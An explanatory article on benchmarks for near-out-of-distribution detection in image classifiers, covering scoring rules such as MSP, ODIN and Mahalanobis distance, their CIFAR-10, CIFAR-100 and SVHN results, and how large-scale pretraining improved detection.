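# Large-scale pretraining and near-out-of-distribution detection benchmarks for image classifiers

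## What is near-out-of-distribution detection, and how is it measured?

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Pictures from the listed classes are called in-distribution (ID), pictures from any other class are called out-of-distribution (OOD), and OOD detection is the task of identifying the OOD pictures. In near-OOD detection, these pictures resemble the listed classes, such as a picture of a leopard shown to a classifier whose list includes cats and dogs but not leopards. A far-OOD picture, such as a photograph of a house number shown to the same classifier, resembles nothing on the list.

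*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the term "out-of-distribution detection" to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). One of that paper's motivating cases was a medical model that gives a confident diagnosis for every patient, including the difficult ones that a doctor ought to see. *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Winkens, Bunel and colleagues, 2020) points out that near outliers are the more common problem in such uses. A diagnostic system will often receive data from patients with unusual combinations of illnesses, but seldom from a completely broken sensor.

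Data can also change while the classes stay the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs receives cartoons. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, call this a covariate shift and distinguish it from a semantic shift, in which new classes appear. They argue that a good classifier should often classify images correctly under a covariate shift, without flagging them as out-of-distribution. It cannot correctly classify an image from a new class, because the right label is not among its options.

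### Why a classifier is confident about things it never saw

A neural network classifier computes one raw number per class, called a logit, then applies the softmax function. Softmax takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. The results add up to 1 over the listed classes, so no probability is assigned to anything outside them. The results also depend only on the differences between logits. A picture with logits of 5 for cat and 0 for dog comes out as 99.3% cat, and so does a picture with logits of −5 and −10, even though both of those logits are low.

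Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute much of classifiers' overconfidence to the exponential in the softmax function, since a small increase in one logit can change the probabilities substantially. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a stronger result for networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by a larger and larger number, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to the multiplier, so softmax pushes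 the probability of the top class towards 1. Under a mild condition, this happens in almost every direction.

Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. The researchers therefore scaled up noise images until the network was confident, clipped the pixels to the legal range, and measured the confidence again. An ordinary classifier of small photographs still gave more than 95% confidence to 99.9% of these clipped images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later offered a remedy for the theoretical problem, with a proof that a suitably built extra class comes to dominate the original ones far from the data.

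That guarantee applies to inputs very far from the training data, and a leopard is not that far from a cat. For near-OOD inputs, the problem starts earlier, in the network's features, the list of numbers that its second-to-last layer computes from a picture. Training a classifier on cats and dogs rewards features that distinguish the two animals, but not features that distinguish either from an airplane. Li and colleagues argue that if an airplane happens to share whatever separates cats from dogs, the classifier may label it as one of them with full confidence, even though it looks like neither.

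### The CIFAR datasets and the house numbers

Much of the research on this problem uses three collections of tiny colour photographs. Krizhevsky describes two of them in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, both drawn from a larger collection of 80 million small images. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of pictures at the same size, but in 100 classes of 600 each. The third collection, Street View House Numbers (SVHN), has more than 600,000 digits from real street scenes, which TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists as 32-by-32 crops.

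CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share no classes, but many classes in one resemble classes in the other. CIFAR-100 has leopards, lions and tigers where CIFAR-10 has cats, wolves and foxes where it has dogs, and cattle and camels where it has horses and deer. The distinction can be very narrow, as with pickup trucks. Krizhevsky excluded them from both the automobile and truck classes of CIFAR-10, where "truck" means only big trucks, but CIFAR-100 has a pickup truck class. A perfect detector for a CIFAR-10 classifier must therefore accept a big truck and reject a pickup. When Winkens and colleagues listed the worst mistakes of their own detector on this task, pickups were the most common class, and the list also included cattle, buses and a streetcar.

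*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) defines the CIFAR-10 pictures as near-OOD and the house numbers as far-OOD for a model trained on CIFAR-100. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) uses OpenOOD, a standard benchmark suite that still sorts its outlier datasets into near and far by their similarity to the ID data.

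Winkens and colleagues measured how similar outlier classes are to the in-distribution (ID) data. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 together, with all 110 labels, and then measured the average probability those classifiers assigned to the ten CIFAR-10 classes when the image came from CIFAR-100. They call the logarithm of this average the "confusion log probability". It is −1.93 for leopards, or about 15%, and −5.34 for oak trees, or about 0.5%. CIFAR-100 is therefore a mixture of near and far outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier. When CIFAR-100 is the ID dataset instead, the ten CIFAR-10 classes all fall between roughly 1% and 7%, and Winkens and colleagues classify that pairing as near-OOD without qualification. So "CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10", with the ID dataset named first, is a different test from "CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100".

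How confident is a classifier on these outliers? Hein and colleagues measured the average top-class probability of ordinarily trained networks.

| Classifier trained on | Its own test images | SVHN | The other CIFAR dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

In both rows, the outliers receive lower confidence than the ID images, and every confidence-based detector depends on that gap. But the CIFAR-10 network is more confident about house numbers than the CIFAR-100 network is about its own test images, so no single cut-off would work for both networks. The house numbers also receive slightly higher confidence than the other CIFAR dataset. "Far" describes how the images relate to the classes, and far outliers may not be easier for a given network to detect than near ones.

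### AUROC and FPR95

A detector uses a scoring rule to turn the network's outputs or features into one number, which is higher for more normal inputs, and accepts inputs that score above a threshold. Accuracy is a poor way to compare detectors because, when outliers are rare, a detector that accepts every input has high accuracy even though it catches no outliers.

The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen ID input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen OOD input, which is the interpretation Hendrycks and Gimpel use. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%.

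Suppose three ID pictures score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two outliers score 0.5 and 0.3. There are six ways to pair an ID picture with an outlier. The ID picture scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.5, so five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is about 83%.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a system in use has to pick one. FPR95 sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, then reports the share of OOD inputs it wrongly accepts. Lower is better. Three ID pictures are too few for a 95% cutoff, but accepting all three requires lowering the threshold to 0.4, which also lets in one of the two outliers. The false positive rate is then 50%, while the AUROC for the same scores is 83%.

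Real detectors can also have a high AUROC and a high FPR95. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tested a CIFAR-10 network against crops from a set of everyday photographs, using the top softmax probability as the score. The AUROC was 95.3%, but the FPR95 was 34.7%. On near-OOD data, detectors with similar AUROCs can also have quite different FPR95s. In a comparison in *RankOOD* (2025) with CIFAR-10 as ID, the top softmax probability reached an AUROC of 88.0% and a distance-based rule called RMDS reached 89.8%, but their FPR95s were 48.2% and 38.9%.

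Neither measure depends on how common outliers are, which matters when a detector is used outside the benchmark. Given 1,000 pictures, 10 of them outliers, a detector with an FPR95 of 48% rejects about 50 normal pictures and catches about 5 outliers, so roughly nine in ten of its rejections are wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel saw this problem and also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on how common outliers are, but AUROC still became the main measure.

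With the top softmax probability as the score, Winkens and colleagues list an AUROC of 86.4% for CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100 and 77.1% for the harder direction, CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10. Fort and colleagues sorted images by hand for the harder direction and reached about 96%. Their version of the task was easier because they had to remember only the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and they do not present this rough estimate as the best a person could do.

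### Two scoring rules, with an example

The top softmax probability has a name, maximum softmax probability or MSP. It is the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016:

MSP(x) = max over classes c of p(y = c | x)

Here p(y = c | x) is the softmax probability of class c for the picture x. The rule needs no extra training and no outliers for tuning. Li and colleagues object that it measures only doubt about which listed class to choose. A photograph that shows objects from two listed classes gets a low top probability even though it is in-distribution, and an outlier that falls well inside the region the model assigns to one class gets a high one. Test results support the objection, with MSP and three similar rules averaging an FPR95 above 60% across 14 models trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet-1k.

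Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed to score the features directly. Write f(x) for the features of picture x, μ_c for the average features of the training pictures in class c, and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how widely features spread around their class averages and which of them vary together. All classes share one Σ. The Mahalanobis score, in the form that Fort and colleagues use, is

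Maha(x) = −min over classes c of ½ (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The score is minus half the squared distance from a picture to the nearest class average, measured in units of the normal spread. A step in a direction where the classes hardly vary therefore counts for more than an equal step in a direction where they vary a lot. The score is 0 for a picture exactly on a class average and decreases as the distance grows. Lee and colleagues leave out the ½, which doesn't change how pictures rank.

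The two rules are closely related. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and all classes share one covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. Lee and colleagues used this to justify fitting Gaussians to the features of a softmax classifier. The relationship also makes it possible to compare the rules on one small example.

Suppose two equally common classes have means (0, 0) and (4, 0) on two features. The features are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 0.25, respectively. An outlier lies at (4, 2), and an ordinary member of the second class lies at (3.5, 0.25).

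The outlier differs from the nearest average, (4, 0), by (0, 2). Squaring each component and dividing by its variance gives 0/1 + 4/0.25 = 16, and half of that is 8, so its Mahalanobis score is −8. The same sum for the other class is 16/1 + 4/0.25 = 32, and half of that is 16. The matching Gaussian classifier uses the negatives of these halves, −8 and −16, as its logits. They differ by 8, so the top probability is 1/(1 + e⁻⁸) = 0.9997. For the ordinary point, the halves are 0.25 and 6.25, which differ by 6, so the top probability is 1/(1 + e⁻⁶) = 0.9975.

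| Point | MSP | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier (4, 2) | 0.9997 | −8 |
| Ordinary point (3.5, 0.25) | 0.9975 | −0.25 |

MSP ranks the outlier as the more normal of the two points, while the Mahalanobis score orders them correctly by a wide margin. MSP gets the order wrong because the second feature adds the same amount to the distance from both classes, so it cancels out of the softmax. An outlier at (4, 200) would still get an MSP of 0.9997.

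However, the example favors the Mahalanobis score by assuming that the network computes the second feature. The first feature is enough to tell the two classes apart, so ordinary training doesn't require the network to learn another. Without the second feature, the outlier lies exactly at the average of the second class and gets a perfect score of 0, while the ordinary point gets −0.125, so now both rules fail.

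Winkens and colleagues built a toy problem of this kind, with two classes that differ only along the first of two dimensions. A score computed from the features of an ordinarily trained network reached an AUROC of 0.67. After extra training that made the features respond to the second dimension as well, the AUROC rose to 1.00. The same problem occurs with photographs. Li and colleagues trained a network on only the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and then tested it on dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

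### Pretraining and the vision transformer

If the missing features are the problem, one remedy is to learn features from far more than the ID classes through pretraining, which means training a network on a large general dataset before adapting it to the task at hand. *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (Ridnik, Noy and colleagues, 2021) describes the two datasets that matter most here, both versions of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet-1k has 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 mutually exclusive classes. ImageNet-21k is the full collection, with 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 classes. Its labels are messier. A picture of a chair may be labelled "chair" or "furniture", and one photograph of a cow is labelled only "animal". It was also less popular for pretraining, partly because of those labels and partly because of its size.

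A pretrained network can be adapted to a new list of classes in several ways. Fine-tuning continues training on the new task and updates the whole network. Linear probing keeps the network frozen and trains only a new final layer on its existing features. A detector can also use the frozen features directly, for example by measuring how far a picture's features lie from those of known ID pictures. *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) tests both a linear probe and a direct score of this kind, computed on the same sort of features. The choice matters for OOD detection because fine-tuning can change which differences between pictures the features still record.

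Until about 2020, most image networks were convolutional. These networks slide small filters across the picture, so they treat a shape the same way wherever it appears. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a vector that also encodes its position. It then processes the patches using attention, much as a language model processes words. In attention, each patch's vector takes in a weighted mix of all the others.

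A ViT lacks a convolutional network's built-in assumptions about images and has to learn their equivalent from data. When trained only on ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.3 million images, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of the same size, according to *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023). After pretraining on ImageNet-21k or Google's even larger JFT dataset, it matched or beat them. Large-scale pretraining is therefore almost a requirement for using a ViT well, which makes it hard to tell how much of any later gain comes from the architecture and how much from the data.

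In 2021 Fort and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, applied the Mahalanobis score from 2018, and raised the best AUROC on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 from 85% to 96%. Neither the network nor the scoring rule was new, and nobody had designed the network to detect outliers. It is unclear whether pretrained models made the purpose-built detectors of the preceding years obsolete or only solved the benchmarks researchers had used to compare them.

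## How did purpose-built detectors work, and how far did they get?

Between 2017 and 2020, most OOD detection researchers started from a convolutional network that had learned only the ID classes. Some looked for a better scoring rule for the trained network, and others changed the training so that outliers would stand out more. Results on far outliers improved quickly. By 2021, according to Fort and colleagues, several detectors had reached an AUROC close to 99% on CIFAR-100 versus SVHN, but the record on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 was about 85%.

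### ODIN

In 2017 Liang and colleagues introduced ODIN, which leaves the trained classifier alone and computes its top softmax probability in a different way. It first divides every logit by a constant T, called the temperature. If z_c(x) is the logit of class c, the score is

S(x; T) = max over classes c of exp(z_c(x)/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j(x)/T)

A temperature of 1 gives ordinary MSP, which depends most on the gap between the top two logits. Liang and colleagues tried temperatures up to 1,000, at which all the probabilities are nearly equal. The small differences that remain depend almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and all the others.

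Suppose a classifier of dogs, cats and trucks gives a picture of a dog the logits 8, 7 and 0, and gives an outlier 4, 2 and 2. MSP is 0.731 for the dog and 0.787 for the outlier, so the outlier wrongly scores higher. The dog's score is lower because it looks a lot like a cat. But its top logit is 4.5 above the average of the other two, compared with 2 for the outlier, and at T = 1,000 the dog scores higher, with 0.33433 against 0.33378. Liang and colleagues saw this pattern in a real network. A dog's logit for "cat" was close to its logit for "dog" and far from those for the vehicles, while an outlier's lower logits were all close together.

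ODIN also alters the picture slightly before scoring it:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

The gradient ∇ₓ shows, for each pixel, whether a higher or lower value would raise the score. ODIN moves every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises it. This reverses the method used to make adversarial examples, in which small pixel changes push a classifier towards the wrong class. For small ε, the log of the score rises by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. That sum tends to be larger for ID pictures, so their scores rise more, which widens the gap between ID and OOD scores.

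ODIN improved detection of far outliers substantially. With a network trained on CIFAR-10 and outliers cropped from Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it cut the FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. Liang and colleagues also built a much harder test by randomly splitting CIFAR-100 into 80 classes for training and 20 to serve as outliers. On this test, ODIN raised the AUROC for the same type of network only from 76.6% to 77.8%, and it still accepted 81% of the outliers at the usual threshold.

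### Mahalanobis distances at every layer

The Mahalanobis score in its simplest form uses only the features from the second-to-last layer. The full detector that Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018 also uses earlier layers, which respond to simpler properties of a picture. It works as follows:

1. At the end of each block of layers, average every channel (the output of one filter) over the whole picture, to get one list of features per block.
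2. From the training pictures, compute the class averages and the shared covariance of these features, separately for each block.
3. For a new picture, shift the pixels slightly to raise the Mahalanobis score, as ODIN does with the softmax score, and compute the score M_ℓ at each block ℓ.
4. Add the scores up with weights: Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ.

The weights α_ℓ come from logistic regression, a simple classifier trained here to separate ID pictures from outliers. A block that doesn't help separate them gets a weight near zero.

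Lee and colleagues measured how much each part contributes on CIFAR-10 versus SVHN, using a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network. MSP had an AUROC of 89.9%, and the Mahalanobis score on the final features had 93.9%. Adding the pixel shift raised the Mahalanobis result to 98.3%, adding the other layers instead raised it to 98.4%, and adding both raised it to 99.1%. Earlier layers often detected outliers better than the last layer when each was used alone.

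### Gram matrices

Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, looked for a mismatch between the class a network predicts and its internal activity. If the network labels a picture "dog" but its layers respond in a way they never did to training pictures labelled "dog", the picture is probably an outlier.

To describe the activity in a layer, they used its Gram matrix. Each channel of a convolutional layer produces a map of where its filter responds in the picture. If F_ℓ holds these maps as rows, the Gram matrix is

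G_ℓ = F_ℓ F_ℓᵀ

The entry for channels i and j is large when both respond strongly at the same places. These matrices are commonly used to represent an image's texture and style. Sastry and Oore also computed higher-order versions, which give more weight to the strongest responses by raising each response to a power of up to 10 before multiplying, then taking the corresponding root.

For each class and entry, the detector stores the smallest and largest values among the training pictures that the network assigned to that class. A new picture's outlier score rises when one of its values falls outside the range stored for its assigned class. If the range for dogs is 2 to 5, a picture labelled "dog" with a value of 6 adds (6 − 5)/5 = 0.2 to its score, and one with a value of 4 adds nothing. The detector sums these deviations within each layer, divides each layer's sum by its average for held-out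 ID pictures so that no layer dominates, and adds the results.

This method needs no outliers at any stage, and it reached 99.5% on CIFAR-10 versus SVHN with a ResNet. It did worse than MSP on the two CIFAR pairs, and Sastry and Oore say it does not work well for near outliers. Some choices that helped with far outliers hurt here. For example, removing the division by layer averages raises the AUROC on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 from about 68% to 75.5%, but lowers it on CIFAR-100 versus SVHN from about 96% to 92%.

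### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, changed the training. They showed the classifier a large set of varied pictures from outside its classes and trained it to be unsure about them. The loss for an ID picture x with label y and an auxiliary outlier x′ is

−log p(y | x) + 0.5 · H(U; p(· | x′))

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution U to the network's prediction, which is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. After ten passes of fine-tuning with this loss, the detector scores new images with ordinary MSP.

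For the CIFAR classifiers, the auxiliary outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of both CIFAR datasets. Hendrycks and colleagues first removed the CIFAR pictures from it. Fine-tuning used only about 1% of the collection, and a fixed set of 50,000 pictures worked almost as well. The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. When CIFAR-100 classes served as the outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, results improved as classes were added, up to about 30, and then levelled off. A CIFAR-100 classifier exposed to the ten CIFAR-10 classes hardly improved. Pictures with added noise didn't work either, because the network memorised the noise pattern.

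Outlier exposure raised the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images with a CIFAR-10 classifier from 87.9% to 93.3%, even though many of those images are near outliers. With the datasets swapped, the AUROC rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%. Outlier exposure also helped little when a classifier of 365 scene types had to detect photographs of 69 other scene types. The AUROC on those photographs rose from 61.5% to 63.1%, while the classifier's average over eight outlier sets rose from 66.5% to 90.6%.

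### Contrastive training and the hybrid model

In 2020, Winkens and colleagues tried to make the network learn richer features from the ID pictures. They used contrastive training, in which the network receives two randomly altered copies of each picture, for example with different crops and colours, and learns to give the two copies similar features and other pictures different ones. Its features must therefore capture what distinguishes one picture from another, even when both have the same label. They combined this with ordinary training on the labels, then fitted a Gaussian to the features of each class and scored pictures by how well their features fit. In their toy problem, adding contrastive training restored the missing dimension.

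Another approach was to model the ID data directly and reject inputs that were improbable under the model. This fails badly on raw pixels. Hendrycks and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, a network that computes a probability density for an image, on CIFAR-10 and used the density as the score. The AUROC was 52.4% against CIFAR-100, barely above chance, and 15.8% against SVHN. The model usually assigned higher densities to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. Outlier exposure raised the AUROC to 68.5% against CIFAR-100 and 75.8% against SVHN.

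A hybrid model by Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimates the density of features instead of pixels. One network turns the image into features, which go to both a classifier and a density model. The classifier and density model train together, so the features must be useful for both, and the density serves as the out-of-distribution score. Fort and colleagues credit this model with the record of about 85% on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10. That was still the record in 2021, so contrastive training had not surpassed it on this pair.

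### The results side by side

Neither Liang and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 pairs in their main tests, but Sastry and Oore later ran both detectors on them. The first four rows below show the detectors' AUROCs, all for the same ResNets. The last two rows are from Hendrycks and colleagues, who used a different convolutional network.

| Detector | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN |
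|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 77.1 | 86.4 | 79.5 | 89.9 |
| ODIN | 77.2 | 85.8 | 93.9 | 96.7 |
| Multi-layer Mahalanobis | 77.5 | 88.2 | 98.4 | 99.1 |
| Gram matrices | 67.9 | 79.0 | 96.0 | 99.5 |
| MSP, second network | 75.4 | 87.9 | 71.4 | 91.8 |
| Outlier exposure, second network | 75.7 | 93.3 | 86.9 | 98.4 |

The Mahalanobis detector beats the MSP baseline by 19 points on CIFAR-100 versus SVHN, but by only 0.4 on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10, where no detector in the table gains even one point over the baseline. Some rules were still about level with MSP on near outliers well after 2020. In the 2025 comparison in *RankOOD*, MSP has an AUROC of 80.3% on near outliers for CIFAR-100, and the distance-based rule RMDS has 80.2%.

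### Why early figures are hard to compare

The biggest problem is that some detectors were tuned on outliers from the same datasets used to test them. For each outlier dataset, Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 pictures and used them to choose ODIN's temperature and pixel shift. Lee and colleagues also used outliers from the test dataset to choose the pixel shift and learn the layer weights, so when the outliers were house numbers, their detector had been partly trained to recognise house numbers.

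Lee and colleagues checked how much this mattered by tuning both their Mahalanobis detector and ODIN on adversarial examples instead, which anyone can make from ID images. On CIFAR-100 versus SVHN with a ResNet, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell from 98.4% to 84.4%, and ODIN's fell from 93.9% to 72.0%, below the 79.5% of untuned MSP. The drop was much smaller on some other pairs, such as CIFAR-10 versus SVHN, where the Mahalanobis detector fell from 99.1% to 95.5%. Gram matrices needed no such tuning, so their 96.0% on CIFAR-100 versus SVHN is arguably a better result than the Mahalanobis detector's 98.4%.

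The choice of network can matter as much as the choice of detector. When Sastry and Oore repeated their tests on DenseNet, another type of convolutional network, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100 fell from 88.2% on the ResNet to 58.5%, while MSP's rose slightly to 89.3%. So a paper could have reported the same detector as slightly better than MSP or far worse, depending on the network.

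How the outlier pictures are prepared also affects the results. Researchers had to fit larger photographs into 32 by 32 pixels, either by shrinking or by cropping them. With the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 99.3% on shrunken pictures from LSUN, a collection of scenes, and 80.2% on cropped ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues treat outliers as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of outliers. It can't be compared directly with the usual FPR95, which Liang and colleagues report. AUROC is the same whichever class is treated as positive.

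### Why the near pair resisted

House numbers differ from CIFAR photographs in texture, colour and the shapes of their edges. The early layers of a network respond to these properties whatever classes it has learned, so a detector can find house numbers with little information about objects. Consistent with this, Sastry and Oore built detectors from one block of layers at a time and found the lower blocks much more informative. Gram matrices themselves describe texture.

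These clues barely help distinguish CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, because both contain small photographs of objects and animals from the same collection. Liang and colleagues measured the statistical distance between sets of images and found that detection tended to get worse as the distance shrank. Their 20 held-out CIFAR-100 classes were by far the closest to the training data.

To detect a near outlier, a network needs features for the kind of object shown, and a network trained only on CIFAR-100 may lack them. CIFAR-100 contains no birds, so the network may place a CIFAR-10 bird near whichever known class shares its colours or background. Fort and colleagues connect the problem to shortcut learning, the tendency of networks to rely on any cue that works well enough on the training task. They plotted the features of a small ResNet trained only on CIFAR-100, using sunflowers and turtles as in-distribution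 classes and cars as outliers. The three groups overlapped, and the cars got low Mahalanobis distances.

The Mahalanobis detector reached only 77.5% on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10, even though it could be tuned on actual CIFAR-10 images. This is good evidence that the necessary features were missing, but it is not conclusive, because the detector reduces each layer to a single distance and may lose useful information.

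CIFAR-100 is also harder to learn. The ResNet that Lee and colleagues used correctly classified 93.7% of CIFAR-10 test images but only 78.3% of CIFAR-100's. A network that misclassifies about a fifth of the test images from its own dataset will often have low confidence on familiar images too, so low confidence is a weaker sign of an outlier. This may explain part of the difference between the two directions.

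Leaving out the labels did not produce the missing features, which suggests that the ID images were too narrow a source to learn them from. *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* compares networks trained contrastively with and without ID labels, scoring images by their distance to the nearest training images. The labels usually helped, but even with them the AUROC was 90.9% on CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100 and 74.3% in the harder, reverse direction.

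## What did pretrained models achieve between 2019 and 2021?

Between 2017 and 2020, pretraining was already routine elsewhere in computer vision, but few researchers building out-of-distribution detectors tried it. Its value was also in some doubt, because He, Girshick and Dollár had shown in 2018 that a network trained from scratch for long enough could match a pretrained one on tasks such as object detection. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) accepted this finding for accuracy but argued that pretraining improves other properties of a network, including its confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

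### Convolutional networks

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a convolutional network on ImageNet-1k images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, then fine-tuned the whole network on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for ten passes through the data. A comparison network of the same design started from random weights and trained for 100 passes. Both used MSP as the scoring rule. The outliers included random noise, textures and photographs of scenes, and none came from the pretraining dataset. The table shows AUROCs averaged over all outlier sets and five runs.

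| ID dataset | Trained from scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.5 | 94.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.4 | 83.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 71.8 | 73.9 |

On CIFAR-100, pretraining added almost 14 points with the same scoring rule. The gain on Tiny ImageNet was much smaller, perhaps partly because the researchers removed Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes, which are also ImageNet classes, from the pretraining data for that experiment.

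Pretraining also brought the networks' confidence on familiar images closer to their accuracy. A classifier that is 80% confident should be right 80% of the time. On CIFAR-100, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 13.3 percentage points to 3.6.

These results show little about near outliers, because most of the outlier sets were far from the CIFAR classes and the averages hide any differences between sets. But they do raise a problem for research on new detectors, because some specialized techniques combine badly with pretraining, as Hendrycks and colleagues warned. Their example came from a neighbouring field, learning from data with wrong labels. One correction method lowered their error measure on CIFAR-100 from 55.4 to 52.6 for networks trained from scratch, but raised it from 39.1 to 42.8 for pretrained ones. A researcher who tested only networks trained from scratch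 would have recommended the method, even though it harmed the pretrained networks, which had lower error to begin with. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore urged others to test new methods on pretrained networks too.

### Text classifiers

The next year, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on text in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020). They trained classifiers to label short movie reviews as positive or negative, then tested them, again with MSP as the score, on text from five other collections, including newsgroup posts about subjects such as motorcycles and space.

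The older classifiers included bag-of-words models, which record which words occur but ignore their order. The rest represented each word as a vector from word2vec or GloVe, two sets of word vectors learned from large amounts of text. Some averaged these vectors, others processed them in sequence (LSTMs), and others slid filters over them (convolutional networks). The newer classifiers were BERT and RoBERTa, transformers pretrained on large amounts of text and then fine-tuned on the reviews.

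| Classifier | Accuracy on reviews | AUROC, newsgroup posts | AUROC, average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 80.6 | 17 | 54.2 |
| word2vec, averaged | 81.4 | 19 | 51.8 |
| word2vec, LSTM | 87.5 | 44 | 49.3 |
| GloVe, convolutional | 84.8 | 64 | 72.5 |
| BERT Base | 91.9 | 83 | 88.1 |
| RoBERTa | 95.6 | 90 | 88.7 |

An AUROC of 17% is far below chance. If you pick a movie review and a newsgroup post at random, the bag-of-words classifier is more confident about the post 83 times out of 100, although the post is not a review. BERT Base is more confident about the review in 83 of 100 such pairs.

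One clear difference that could explain the improvement is how much of the network is pretrained. GloVe supplies only a vector for each word, so the network that combines the words has to learn from the reviews alone, whereas in BERT that network is also pretrained. Higher accuracy doesn't explain the improvement, because the LSTM classified reviews more accurately than the convolutional network but had an average AUROC 23 points lower. The amount of pretraining text doesn't explain it either, since GloVe was trained on roughly 840 billion words and word pieces and BERT on only about 3 billion.

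Hendrycks and colleagues called detection with these models "still far from perfect". When set to catch 95% of the outliers, BERT Base also rejected a third of the ordinary reviews on average, and RoBERTa rejected 43% despite its slightly higher AUROC. Newsgroup posts are not very similar to movie reviews, so this was still mostly a far-OOD test.

### Pretrained networks as feature extractors

A third group of researchers dropped training on the ID data altogether. Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020), in *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, took a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, enlarged each small picture to the size the network expects, and recorded the features just before its final layer. They scored a new picture y by its distance to the most similar training pictures:

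d(y) = (1/k) Σ ‖f − f(y)‖²

Here f(y) is the list of features for the new picture, and the sum runs over the k training pictures whose features f lie nearest to it. A large distance marks an anomaly. Nearest-neighbour methods are decades old. The only number to choose is k, and 2 usually worked best, though other values did almost as well.

The task was one-class anomaly detection. The researchers chose one CIFAR-10 class, such as cats, as normal and trained the detector on the 5,000 training images from that class. They then tested it on all 10,000 test images, 1,000 from the normal class and 9,000 from the other nine. They repeated this for each of the ten classes and averaged the AUROCs.

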